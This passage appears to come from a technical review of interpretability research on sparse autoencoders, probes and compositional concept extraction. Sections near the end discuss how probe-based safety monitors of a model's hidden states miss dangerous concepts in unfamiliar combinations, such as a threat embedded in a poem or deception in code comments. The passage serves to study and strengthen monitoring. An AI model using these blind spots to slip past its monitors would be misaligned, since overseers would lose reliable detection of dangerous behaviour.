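However, a dictionary of compounds has to be larger than one of basic features. Covering m colours and n shapes takes m + n basic features but m × n compounds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes, which need six basic features or nine compounds. Twenty colours and 30 shapes would need 50 basic features or 600 compounds. Enlarging a dictionary may therefore produce more compounds rather than a cleaner list of basic concepts.

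An SAE can also learn compounds for only the common combinations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", so the compound saves less the more often its parts occur separately.

A strong penalty can also erase distinctions between related concepts. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the penalty is λ for each active feature. Suppose a text mentions k kinds of fruit, and each differs from a shared "fruit" direction by a perpendicular step of length α. Using a separate feature for each kind gives a total penalty of kλ and no error. Using a single "fruit" feature gives a penalty of λ and an error of kα², so the total loss is lower when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). For apples,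 bananas and pears together, that threshold is 1.5α².

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Researchers distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can depart from a list of basic concepts:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Splitting | One feature for capital L and another for small l, but none for the letter in general |
| Absorption | A feature for words starting with S that is silent on "short" |
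| Composition | A feature for "blue square" in place of separate ones for "blue" and "square" |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied the first two with a task that is easy to check. They had Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, name the first letter of a word after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the most similar feature in SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for the model. No SAE did as well as the probes.

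One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed words and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. This feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the hidden state.

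Turning off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S far more than turning off any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from that feature, turning it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the information about S, but the SAE represented that information as part of "short".

They reproduced the effect with artificial hidden states made from four perpendicular concepts. An SAE with four features recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, as "short" occurs only with S, the first feature was inactive whenever the second was active, and the second feature's direction became the sum of both concepts. The arithmetic is the same as for the red triangle, except that the compound needs no extra entry, because "short" never occurs without S and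 an entry for "short and starts with S" can therefore replace the entry for "short".

This may be why absorption is so widespread. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more often in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes over, so the true rate is probably higher.

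Splitting is often harmless, because a researcher can find both features for L and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice, because people usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, and those can't include texts where it doesn't activate. Someone who relied on a single feature to detect deception could therefore miss whole categories of deception.

### Breaking features into smaller ones

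Leask and colleagues took an SAE for GPT-2 small with 49,152 directions and trained a second SAE on those directions to see whether they were compounds. The second SAE had 2,304 directions. It used about four of them to rebuild each original direction and explained 55% of the variance in the originals. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given such a breakdown and five descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the description of the original feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

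The second dictionary also resembled an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features trained on the model itself, so many features in the large SAE seem to be partly combinations of features a smaller SAE would learn.

But the smaller dictionaries were missing concepts. Leask and colleagues took features from an SAE with 1,536 features and added them one at a time to an SAE with 768. Some made the reconstruction worse, because the small SAE already contained the same information, but others improved it. The larger SAE had 657 features with no close counterpart in the small one, including one for "make sure". Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

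There is strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the evidence that the larger dictionary consists of compounds is weaker. Nearly half the variance remains unexplained, so its directions may contain more than the meaningful pieces found in them. An "Einstein" direction could also overlap with "scientist" even if the model represents Einstein as a concept in its own right, just as a vector for "dog" may contain the vector for "mammal".

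### Features that return in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that every hidden state is a sum of a few basic features, and that these features occur in enough different combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that still reproduces every hidden state exactly needs at least twice as many features for some of those states. They also prove that, under further conditions, larger SAEs should recover more of the basic features, starting with the most common.

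They tested these predictions on two embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

Some general features disappeared and then came back as the SAEs got larger. In the SAE with 512 features, the best feature for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of examples beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 features, because separate features were active on those examples instead, and rose to 95% with 131,072. The drop disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many features at a time as the largest.

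This could explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features, but the average number active at once stayed between 35 and 44. In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active features from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew, which left less reason to merge concepts. The two groups also studied different kinds of model, so only an experiment that varies both dictionary size and the limit on the same language model could resolve the disagreement. A direction that appears at every dictionary size could still be a compound, since a very common compound might be worth including in every dictionary.

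### Proposed repairs

The best-known fix is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the previous one. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the hidden state using only its own features. A general feature in the smallest dictionary therefore has to activate on "short", even if a feature added later also covers the word, because otherwise the smallest dictionary would reconstruct "short" badly.

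Jin and colleagues' method, C2R, instead changes how the penalty treats features with similar directions. It squares each feature's activations across a batch of inputs, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose a concept appears with strength 1 in 100 inputs. One feature that covers them all costs √100 = 10, while two features that cover 50 each cost √50 + √50, or about 14.1. The L1 penalty would be 100 either way. They compared the methods on Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries with 65,536 features and averaging over five runs:

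| Method | Overlap between features | Absorption | Match to the model's original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, a standard SAE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.960 |
| C2R | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.963 |

Lower is better in the first two columns, and a perfect match in the last would be 1. Jin and colleagues measure composition by overlap, the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour. This measure is imperfect because compounds with no parts in common, such as "red triangle" and "blue square", can be perpendicular, so a dictionary can score well and still contain compounds. C2R also penalises overlap directly, so a low score for C2R is partly due to that penalty.

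*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each feature below the top level has a parent and can be active only when the parent is, so a child can't be active in place of its parent. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and slightly worse on composition, but they reconstructed the hidden states more accurately. They also found many more convincing pairs of general and specific features. Their main drawback is that many of their features are never active.

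Cao and colleagues also show why it isn't enough to check that a parent is active whenever its child is. In one SAE, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. So they also require both features' directions to be similar to the direction of a probe trained to detect the child concept.

Another approach is to keep the features that affect the model's output most. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B and estimated how much each general feature affected the model's next-word predictions. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect, then trained a new SAE around it. After seven rounds, 197 features had been kept in both of the last two selections. SAEs built around these features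 had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and were better for changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others. But when only a few features could be active at a time, their features became much harder to describe in words.

A researcher can also avoid unwanted compounds by choosing the concepts in advance. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, using the text embeddings that guide the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They labelled about 1,500 prompts with concepts such as "blond hair" and "on horseback", and gave each concept ten learned numbers that are the same in every prompt containing it. The numbers are zero in all other prompts, so the method needs no sparsity penalty.

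El Harzli and colleagues swapped the numbers for one hair colour with those for another. The hair changed correctly in all of the images they inspected, more than 50, though some edits also altered other parts of the picture. The researchers note that hair colour may be an easy case, and they did not compare their method with others. The method also can't discover a concept that nobody has listed. If the generator represents some combination as a single unit, this dictionary will still describe it as a sum of the listed parts.

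### When a compound is the right unit

Some compounds are units for the model itself, although all these repairs treat "red triangle" as a mistake. One example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Neither digit alone determines the last digit of the sum, so the calculation requires something that responds to the pair. An explanation that listed only "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" would leave out the step that produces the final 5. Einstein may be a similar case, since a model can't recall his birthday from "famous German scientist", which also describes Max Planck.

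The reconstruction error can't show which description is right, because the hidden state (1, 1) is the same whether one calls it "red plus triangle" or "red triangle". The answer depends on how later layers respond to it. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes measuring this by removing features separately and together. Suppose removing either "red" or "triangle" alone lowers an answer's score by 3. If the two contribute independently, removing both should lower the score by 6. If a later layer responds only when both are present, removing both lowers the score by only 3, and "red triangle" is the better unit for that layer.

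The right unit can also change from one layer to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku presumably has to represent the digits 6 and 9 separately before it can respond to them as a pair. If so, a dictionary of single digits would suit the earlier layer, and a dictionary of pairs would suit the later one.

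## Whether extracted concepts survive new combinations

If a tool has found the concepts a network uses, its output for a new combination of them should follow from its outputs for the parts. A feature for "red" should be active for a red triangle as well as a red square. A probe trained to detect threats in emails should also detect a threat in a poem. This matters most for monitors, programs that check a model's hidden states for signs of danger, because dangerous inputs may combine concepts in ways missing from the monitor's training data.

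### From "shovel" to "yellow shovel"

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests SAEs on the premise that a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The features active on "yellow shovel" should be roughly those for "shovel" plus those for "yellow", so the adjective should add features without removing any.

They put 200 nouns into sentences like "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives, one at a time. At each step, they recorded which features were active on the noun itself and calculated the share of its original features that had disappeared:

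R = |F₀ \ Fₖ| / |F₀|

F₀ is the set of features active on the bare noun, Fₖ is the set active on the same noun after k adjectives, and F₀ \ Fₖ contains the features in F₀ that are missing from Fₖ. If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 35 of them remain active in "yellow shovel", R is 15/50, or 30%.

R was typically between 20% and 60%. Bolik and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the losses were similar in all of them. After one adjective, early layers lost the fewest features, while the rate in deeper layers levelled off at around 50%. Further adjectives raised the rate by roughly another 20 percentage points. Adding the first adjective to a bare noun usually removed more features than adding any later one.

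SAEs can pass this test in principle. Bolik and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial hidden states made by adding known, nearly perpendicular directions. They compared the features active for a pair of directions with those active for each direction alone. In a space with 50 dimensions, the two sets mostly agreed, with overlap scores typically between 0.8 and 1. In a space with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 directions, narrow SAEs failed but wide ones passed. However, all these pairs would have occurred together by chance during training, so the result doesn't show that SAEs can handle new pairs. Unfamiliarity alone is also unlikely to explain the losses in real models, because "yellow shovel" is not an unusual phrase.

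Some SAEs will fail this test regardless of what the model does. If a TopK SAE uses 32 features for "shovel", it must also use 32 for "yellow shovel". If five of those are new, five of the original features must drop out, so R is at least 16%. The GPT-2 Small SAEs are TopK SAEs, so some of their feature loss is unavoidable. The Gemma SAEs can use more features when there is more to represent, but they lost features too.

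### Does the SAE lose the concept, or does the model?

A feature can disappear because the SAE misses something that is still in the hidden state, or because the model now represents the noun differently. Attention carries information from "yellow" to the position of "shovel", so the hidden state there changes, and some of the changes would be reasonable. A yellow shovel may be a child's beach toy, so features related to building work could fade. A feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off, because "shovel" now follows an adjective. That might be why the first adjective has the largest effect. All these losses count as failures in R. Adding a word that gives almost no information about the object, such as "particular", would show how much of R comes from grammar alone.

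Bolik and colleagues looked for the lost features in earlier layers by running the same SAE on those layers' hidden states. In Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the features lost in middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that the model still uses many of the lost features. That conclusion seems too strong to me, since a feature can be active in an early layer without affecting the output, and an SAE trained on one layer may give inaccurate results on another. But the result does suggest that an SAE applied to a single layer can miss information that was available earlier.

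Absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one, doesn't seem to be the main cause. The Gemma SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, and they showed much the same pattern of losses as the others. The comparison is imperfect because the other SAEs were trained on different models.

Interference between overlapping directions may contribute to the loss of features. When Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of feature directions to Gemma's hidden states, some early and middle layers lost about as many features as they did with real adjectives. The deep layers lost the most features with real adjectives, but fewer with random combinations.

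A probe could help settle whether the concept is lost in the hidden state or only in the SAE. If a probe for shovels still works on "yellow shovel" when the SAE's shovel features no longer activate, the hidden state still contains the information and the SAE has failed to capture it.

### Concepts that a network stores but a probe can't read

Probes can also fail on new combinations, even when the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, write the hypothesis as

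y = Wz

where z lists how strongly each concept is present, each column of W is one concept's direction, and y is the hidden state. Under superposition, there are more concepts in z than dimensions in y.

In their simplest case, three concepts share two dimensions and at most two are present at once. The training data contain z₁ with z₂ and z₂ with z₃, but never z₁ with z₃. Suppose z₁ is "threat" with direction (1, 0), z₂ is "email" with direction (0, 1), and z₃ is "poem" with direction (−1, −1). Each strength lies between 0 and 1, and a probe has to report whether "threat" is above 0.5. Reading the first number of the hidden state works perfectly on the training data:

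| Text | Hidden state | Probe's reading of "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in an email (training) | (z₁, z₂) | z₁ |
| Poem in an email (training) | (−z₃, z₂ − z₃) | −z₃ |
| Threat in a poem (new) | (z₁ − z₃, −z₃) | z₁ − z₃ |

When a threat appears in a poem, which is the new combination, "poem" lowers the probe's reading. If the threat has strength 0.9 and the poem 0.6, the hidden state is (0.3, −0.6), so the probe reads 0.3 and misses the threat. If all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, it misses three-quarters of the threats in poems. No linear probe could measure "threat" exactly in all three kinds of text, because it would have to be perpendicular to both "email" and "poem", and no nonzero vector in two dimensions is perpendicular to both.

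Yet the hidden state contains enough information to find the threat. If (0.3, −0.6) came from a threat in an email, the "email" strength would have to be −0.6. If it came from a poem in an email, the "poem" strength would have to be −0.3. Strengths can't be negative, so it must have come from a threat of strength 0.9 in a poem of strength 0.6. A method that searches for the right combination can therefore detect a concept that a linear probe can't.

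Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove that in two-dimensional arrangements of this kind, the probe's errors on the new combination are always misses. With more dimensions, an unfamiliar concept could cause false alarms or misses, depending on whether its direction points towards the probe's or away from it.

### How many dimensions a probe needs

A probe with vector b measures b·y, which is the sum of zⱼ(b·wⱼ) over all the concepts present, where wⱼ is the direction for concept j. One of these terms comes from the concept the probe is meant to detect, and the rest are interference. If k concepts are present, their small overlaps with b can add up, so keeping the error below ε for every combination requires each overlap to be below about ε/k. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the number of dimensions this requires grows roughly with k². For a method that searches for the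 right combination, the number grows roughly with k.

For a million concepts with 100 present at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate:

- **Searching for the combination:** k ln(m/k) = 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions, where m is the number of concepts.
- **Linear probes:** (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k) = (10,000/4.6) × 9.2 ≈ 20,000 dimensions.

A typical hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the search but far too few for the probes. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers they give are rough. Adding a threshold and a nonlinear output to the probe doesn't help much.

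The figure for probes is also a worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if the directions are random, the number of dimensions needed to read a typical combination grows only in proportion to k. With 100 concepts present at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in a single probe's reading would usually be about √(100/4,096), or 0.16, which would rarely be enough to move the reading across a threshold of 0.5.

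Real directions aren't random, however. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may therefore have similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to detect. "Christmas" would then be harder to detect in "Christmas in July". So a probe could do well on most text and fail mainly on unusual combinations.

There is also reason to expect real models to do better than the worst case. Each layer begins by applying linear operations to its input, so a concept that a linear probe can't read is also hard for the next layer to use in one step. Training should therefore keep useful concepts readable, at least in common combinations. But it may not, because a network can instead decode a concept over several steps, as one of Zhang and McCoy's number-reversing networks seems to do.

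### Why SAEs fail when the problem has a solution

An SAE's encoder isn't linear, so it might seem able to avoid the probe's problem. But it turns a hidden state into feature activations in a single pass, with weights that training has fitted to familiar combinations. Sparse coding, an older method, has no encoder. It solves a new problem for each input, looking for the activations h that minimise

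½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

As in SAE training, the two terms are the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty. The method usually starts with all activations at zero and improves them over a hundred or more rounds.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts. One target concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. A simple classifier then predicted from each method's output whether the target's strength was above 0.5.

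When they gave sparse coding the correct dictionary W, it scored about 97% on the new combinations at every size, so the task is solvable. Keeping the SAEs' dictionaries and replacing only their encoders with sparse coding barely helped. The average correlation between the recovered and true concepts was about 0.15–0.4 with either the original encoders or sparse coding, compared with 0.75–0.95 when sparse coding learned its own dictionary. Even the best value of λ gave only a modest improvement. Most of the SAEs had learned directions that differed substantially from the true ones, and better inference couldn't correct for this.

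TopK SAEs were an exception in small problems. With 100 concepts, the directions they learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With 5,000 concepts, ten of them present at a time, they activated about ten features, but only 3% of those were correct.

The encoder can fail too. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE a larger encoder in the example with three concepts and two dimensions. The SAE then recovered the concepts in familiar combinations almost perfectly, but it encoded every case of the new combination as a familiar one. So even a correct dictionary may be of little use without a better way to infer which concepts are present.

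With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored about 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it fell behind the probe because it could no longer learn the right directions. More data helped in small problems. With 100 concepts, going from 100 to 1,000 training examples raised the correlation between the extracted and true concepts from about 0.5 to 0.98, while most SAEs improved only slightly even with 100,000 examples.

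The data also have to be varied. Peng and colleagues point out that if two concepts always occur together, no method can learn from those data to separate them.

### Tests on real models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used the methods to classify texts from the hidden states of two small language models. The eight datasets included product reviews, news articles and computer code. Average accuracy was:

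| Model | Sparse coding | Probe on the hidden states | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.4% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.8% | 95.6% | 94.6% |

Sparse coding with a learned dictionary is practical for real hidden states, at least with the 16,384 features Barin-Pacela and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B. Its advantage over an ordinary probe is tiny, and for Pythia-70M it is about as large as the variation between runs. These datasets also don't test new combinations. The researchers know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so they observed failures on new combinations only in their artificial data.

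SAEs can lose information even when concepts aren't combined in new ways. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on the original hidden states recognised the classes in Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, with an F1 score of 0.998. The best combinations of SAE features scored 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for one with ReLU units. The classifier made more use of labels, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the hidden states clearly contained information that these combinations of features did not capture.

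As a compromise, Vompa tried SAEs whose encoders correct their activations over several rounds. It tested them by replacing a model's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much the model's prediction error rose. For the image model CLIP, both kinds of iterative encoder cut this rise by about half or more. For the language model Qwen3-4B, one kind cut it from 0.100 to 0.041, but the other increased it to 0.132 after 16 rounds. Since different encoders suit different models, there may be no single replacement for the standard SAE.

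### What this means for monitors

A monitor's high score on ordinary test data is weak evidence that it will handle unfamiliar combinations well. The probe in the threat example classified its training data perfectly but missed most threats in poems. A better check is to leave some combinations out of the training data and test on those. For example, developers could train a deception probe on deceptive emails, honest emails and honest code comments, then test it on deceptive code comments. They should count misses and false alarms separately, because a probe that misses most of the rare cases can still have high overall accuracy.

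If the probe fails on a combination missing from its training data, the developers can add examples of that combination. This works if some linear probe can detect the concept in all the combinations. In the threat example, no linear probe can do so exactly, so the developers would need a more flexible detector, such as a small network with a hidden layer. That detector would still need examples of threats in poems, because the other examples don't determine how it should classify them.

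SAE features need even more caution. If a single adjective can switch off up to half of a noun's features, the absence of one feature is poor evidence that a concept is absent. For a known concept, a probe trained on the hidden states is usually the better choice, since probes did at least as well as the SAEs in the tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. SAEs are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for, which the developers can then label and test with a probe.

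## Explaining a decision by combinations of concepts

A probe detects one concept at a time, but a decision can depend on several. A classifier may call a photograph a swimming hole because it contains water that isn't blue, and a language model may connect "green hand" with beginners only because both words are present. Researchers can explain such decisions by writing a logical formula for a single neuron, finding concept vectors that can be added together, or measuring how much several parts of an input contribute jointly.

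### Formulas for single neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. The method needs photographs with labels for the objects, parts and colours at each pixel. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixels where it responded most strongly, then searched for the formula that best matched those pixels. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU):

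IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of these holds)

Suppose the photographs contain 140 pixels of water, and a neuron is active on 100 pixels, 60 of which are water. The IoU of "water" is 60/180, or 0.33. If 50 of the water pixels are blue and the neuron is inactive on all of them, "water AND NOT blue" has an IoU of 60/130, or 0.46.

With 1,105 concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. It scores single concepts and keeps the ten best, then repeatedly extends each with another concept and keeps the ten best results. For one neuron, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15 and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. The best single label for another neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that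 the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields.

An IoU of 0.099 is still low. It means that the neuron and its formula share only about a tenth of all the pixels that either one picks out. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Other formulas only looked arbitrary. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that detected vertical rails, for which the photographs had no label.

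The scene classifier tended to be more accurate on images that activated neurons with well-fitting formulas (r = 0.31). A network that judged whether one sentence follows from another tended to be less accurate on inputs that activated such neurons (r = −0.60). Many of its neurons with simple formulas responded to shortcuts, such as the word "nobody" in the second sentence, which the network took as a sign of contradiction. A neuron can therefore be easy to describe because it does something too simple for the task.

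Mu and Andreas then used the formulas to make "copy-paste" images to fool the classifier. The neuron for non-blue water contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto", even in some networks they had not analysed. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed ResNet-18's answer to "clean room", because a neuron that supports this answer also responds to ice. This edit did not work across networks.

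These edits show that the formulas can predict a classifier's mistakes. The edits are weaker evidence that a particular neuron caused a mistake, because turning water blue also affects many other neurons. Changing only that neuron's activation would be a more direct test.

### How the search and the labels affect a formula

Beam search can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best one within the usual limits on length and form. Beam search had missed this formula for 9% of the neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The improvement was small, with the average IoU rising from 0.073 to 0.077 for the ResNet neurons whose formula changed.

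A formula can also imply something about a neuron that can't be checked against the available photographs. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no photograph contained both. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but excludes dining rooms only for flowers.

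The choice of photographs can matter much more. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin replaced human labels with a model that can outline any concept the user names, and tested this on a network trained to identify bird species. When they used an existing set of labelled everyday scenes, the explanations of the network's neurons included "car" and "pool table", which are irrelevant to the bird photographs it was trained on. "Pool table" had an IoU of 0.328, more than four times the average for the strongest activations when they used bird photographs and suitable concepts. In a study with 100 participants, the explanations from everyday scenes scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, and those from bird photographs scored 4.30. A high IoU therefore doesn't show that an explanation is relevant to the network's task.

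### Concept vectors that add up

A formula for one neuron can't capture a concept that the network spreads over many neurons. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) instead looked for directions in the embeddings of images and texts, wanting concept vectors whose sums would represent combinations of concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, gave one vector that picked out white birds and another that picked out small birds, but their sum did not pick out small white birds.

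To find out why, they took the embeddings of images with known labels, subtracted the overall average from each, and then averaged the results for each concept. For images of coloured shapes, colours were nearly perpendicular to shapes. Red and sphere, for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.03. But red, green and blue had similarities of about −0.5 with each other.

The −0.5 follows from the subtraction. If the three colours are equally common, their vectors r, g and b now add up to zero. Taking the dot product with r gives

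r·r + r·g + r·b = 0

If the vectors have length one and are equally far apart, r·g and r·b must both be −0.5. PCA can't return these three vectors because it makes every pair perpendicular. Clustering and dictionary learning (which includes SAEs) can return them, but these methods don't require colours to be perpendicular to shapes.

Stein and colleagues' method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), makes concepts from different attributes perpendicular and leaves those within an attribute free to overlap. It works as follows:

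1. Find a small set of directions along which the embeddings form tight, well-separated clusters, and use the centre of each cluster as a concept vector. The clusters might correspond to red, green and blue.
2. Remove everything along those directions from the embeddings.
3. Repeat the search on what is left. Any new concepts, such as shapes, must be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

The user chooses how many attributes to look for and how many concepts each should have, and names the concepts by looking at examples. Stein and colleagues first tested CCE on three datasets with known concepts:

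| Dataset | Similarity to the known concept vectors (CCE / best other method) | Precision in recognising combinations from their parts (CCE / best other method) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 0.99 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Birds | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| True and false statements | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

CCE came closest to the known vectors on all three datasets, but it recognised combinations better than the other methods only for the coloured shapes. Even the known vectors scored only 0.81 for birds and 0.63 for statements, so part of the problem is that these embeddings aren't neat sums of concept vectors. CCE also did best on a third measure, how closely sums of concept vectors match the embeddings, though by small margins for the birds and the statements.

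Stein and colleagues then used the full bird and statement datasets and added skin lesions and newsgroup posts, for five datasets in total. CCE found an unlabeled concept for birds in people's hands, and adding it to "white birds" picked out white birds in hands. With enough concepts, linear classifiers trained on CCE's concept scores outperformed those trained on scores from the other unsupervised methods. The scores explain these new classifiers, but the original model may use its embeddings differently.

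Stein and colleagues also proved that compositional concepts should have this geometry, but their proof treats the vectors for combinations as random. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give a stronger argument. They considered concepts with two values each and linear classifiers trained on different subsets of the combinations. If the classifiers all recognise every combination and agree on the probabilities, the embeddings must be sums of one vector per concept, and changing different concepts must move the embedding in perpendicular directions. In CLIP, DINO and a similar model, SigLIP, such sums explained only about 40–60% of the variation in the embeddings, and the directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09–0.12 rather than 0. Because CCE makes the directions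 exactly perpendicular, it may distort concepts that overlap slightly in the model.

Adding vectors also doesn't require both concepts to be present. In CCE, the score for a combination is a weighted sum of the scores for its parts. With equal weights, an image that scores 0.9 for "white" and 0.1 for "small" ties with one that scores 0.5 for both. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) instead represents each concept in a language model as a set of directions and defines AND by what two sets share. The sets for sentiment and political leaning overlapped by only about 0.19, where 1 would mean they were identical, and this is too little for a meaningful AND. The nearly perpendicular directions that make addition work also make this kind of AND less useful.

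Stein and colleagues note that CCE doesn't cover idioms such as "hot dog" and can't distinguish a blue car that is small for a car from a car that is small and blue. It also needs many examples of each concept. *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last problem by using an image generator to extract an object and its attributes from a single picture. The method works in hyperbolic space, a curved space well suited to hierarchies, so that it can represent which attributes belong to which object.

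### Measuring a joint effect

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023), the example of a combination is "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. To measure such an effect, a researcher hides different parts of an input and records the model's output each time. Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in T are visible. The Harsanyi interaction of a set of parts S, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is

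I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The alternating signs subtract what smaller groups already contribute.

Suppose A is "green", B is "hand", and v is the model's score for "beginner". The score is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only A visible, 0.2 with only B and 0.9 with both. Then:

- I(A) = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1
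- I(B) = 0.2 − 0 = 0.2
- I(AB) = 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.6

Two-thirds of the score comes from the combination. The better-known Shapley value gives each part a single number, its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could appear. "Green" adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. "Hand" adds 0.2 or 0.8, so its value is 0.5. Each word gets its own effect plus half of the joint effect. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that, in general, the Shapley value divides every Harsanyi interaction equally among its parts.

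As a result, two very different models can have the same Shapley values:

| Model | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Joint effect | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Adds two separate clues | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 and 0.5 |

Removing "hand" lowers the first model's score to 0.1 and the second's to 0.4. The Shapley values don't show this difference.

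### Whether a few interactions are enough

The interactions always add up exactly to the model's output, but this would be true of any function, so it isn't evidence that they match anything the model has learned. An input with ten parts has 1,024 subsets, each with its own interaction, and a list that long explains little. The approach becomes useful if only a few of the interactions matter.

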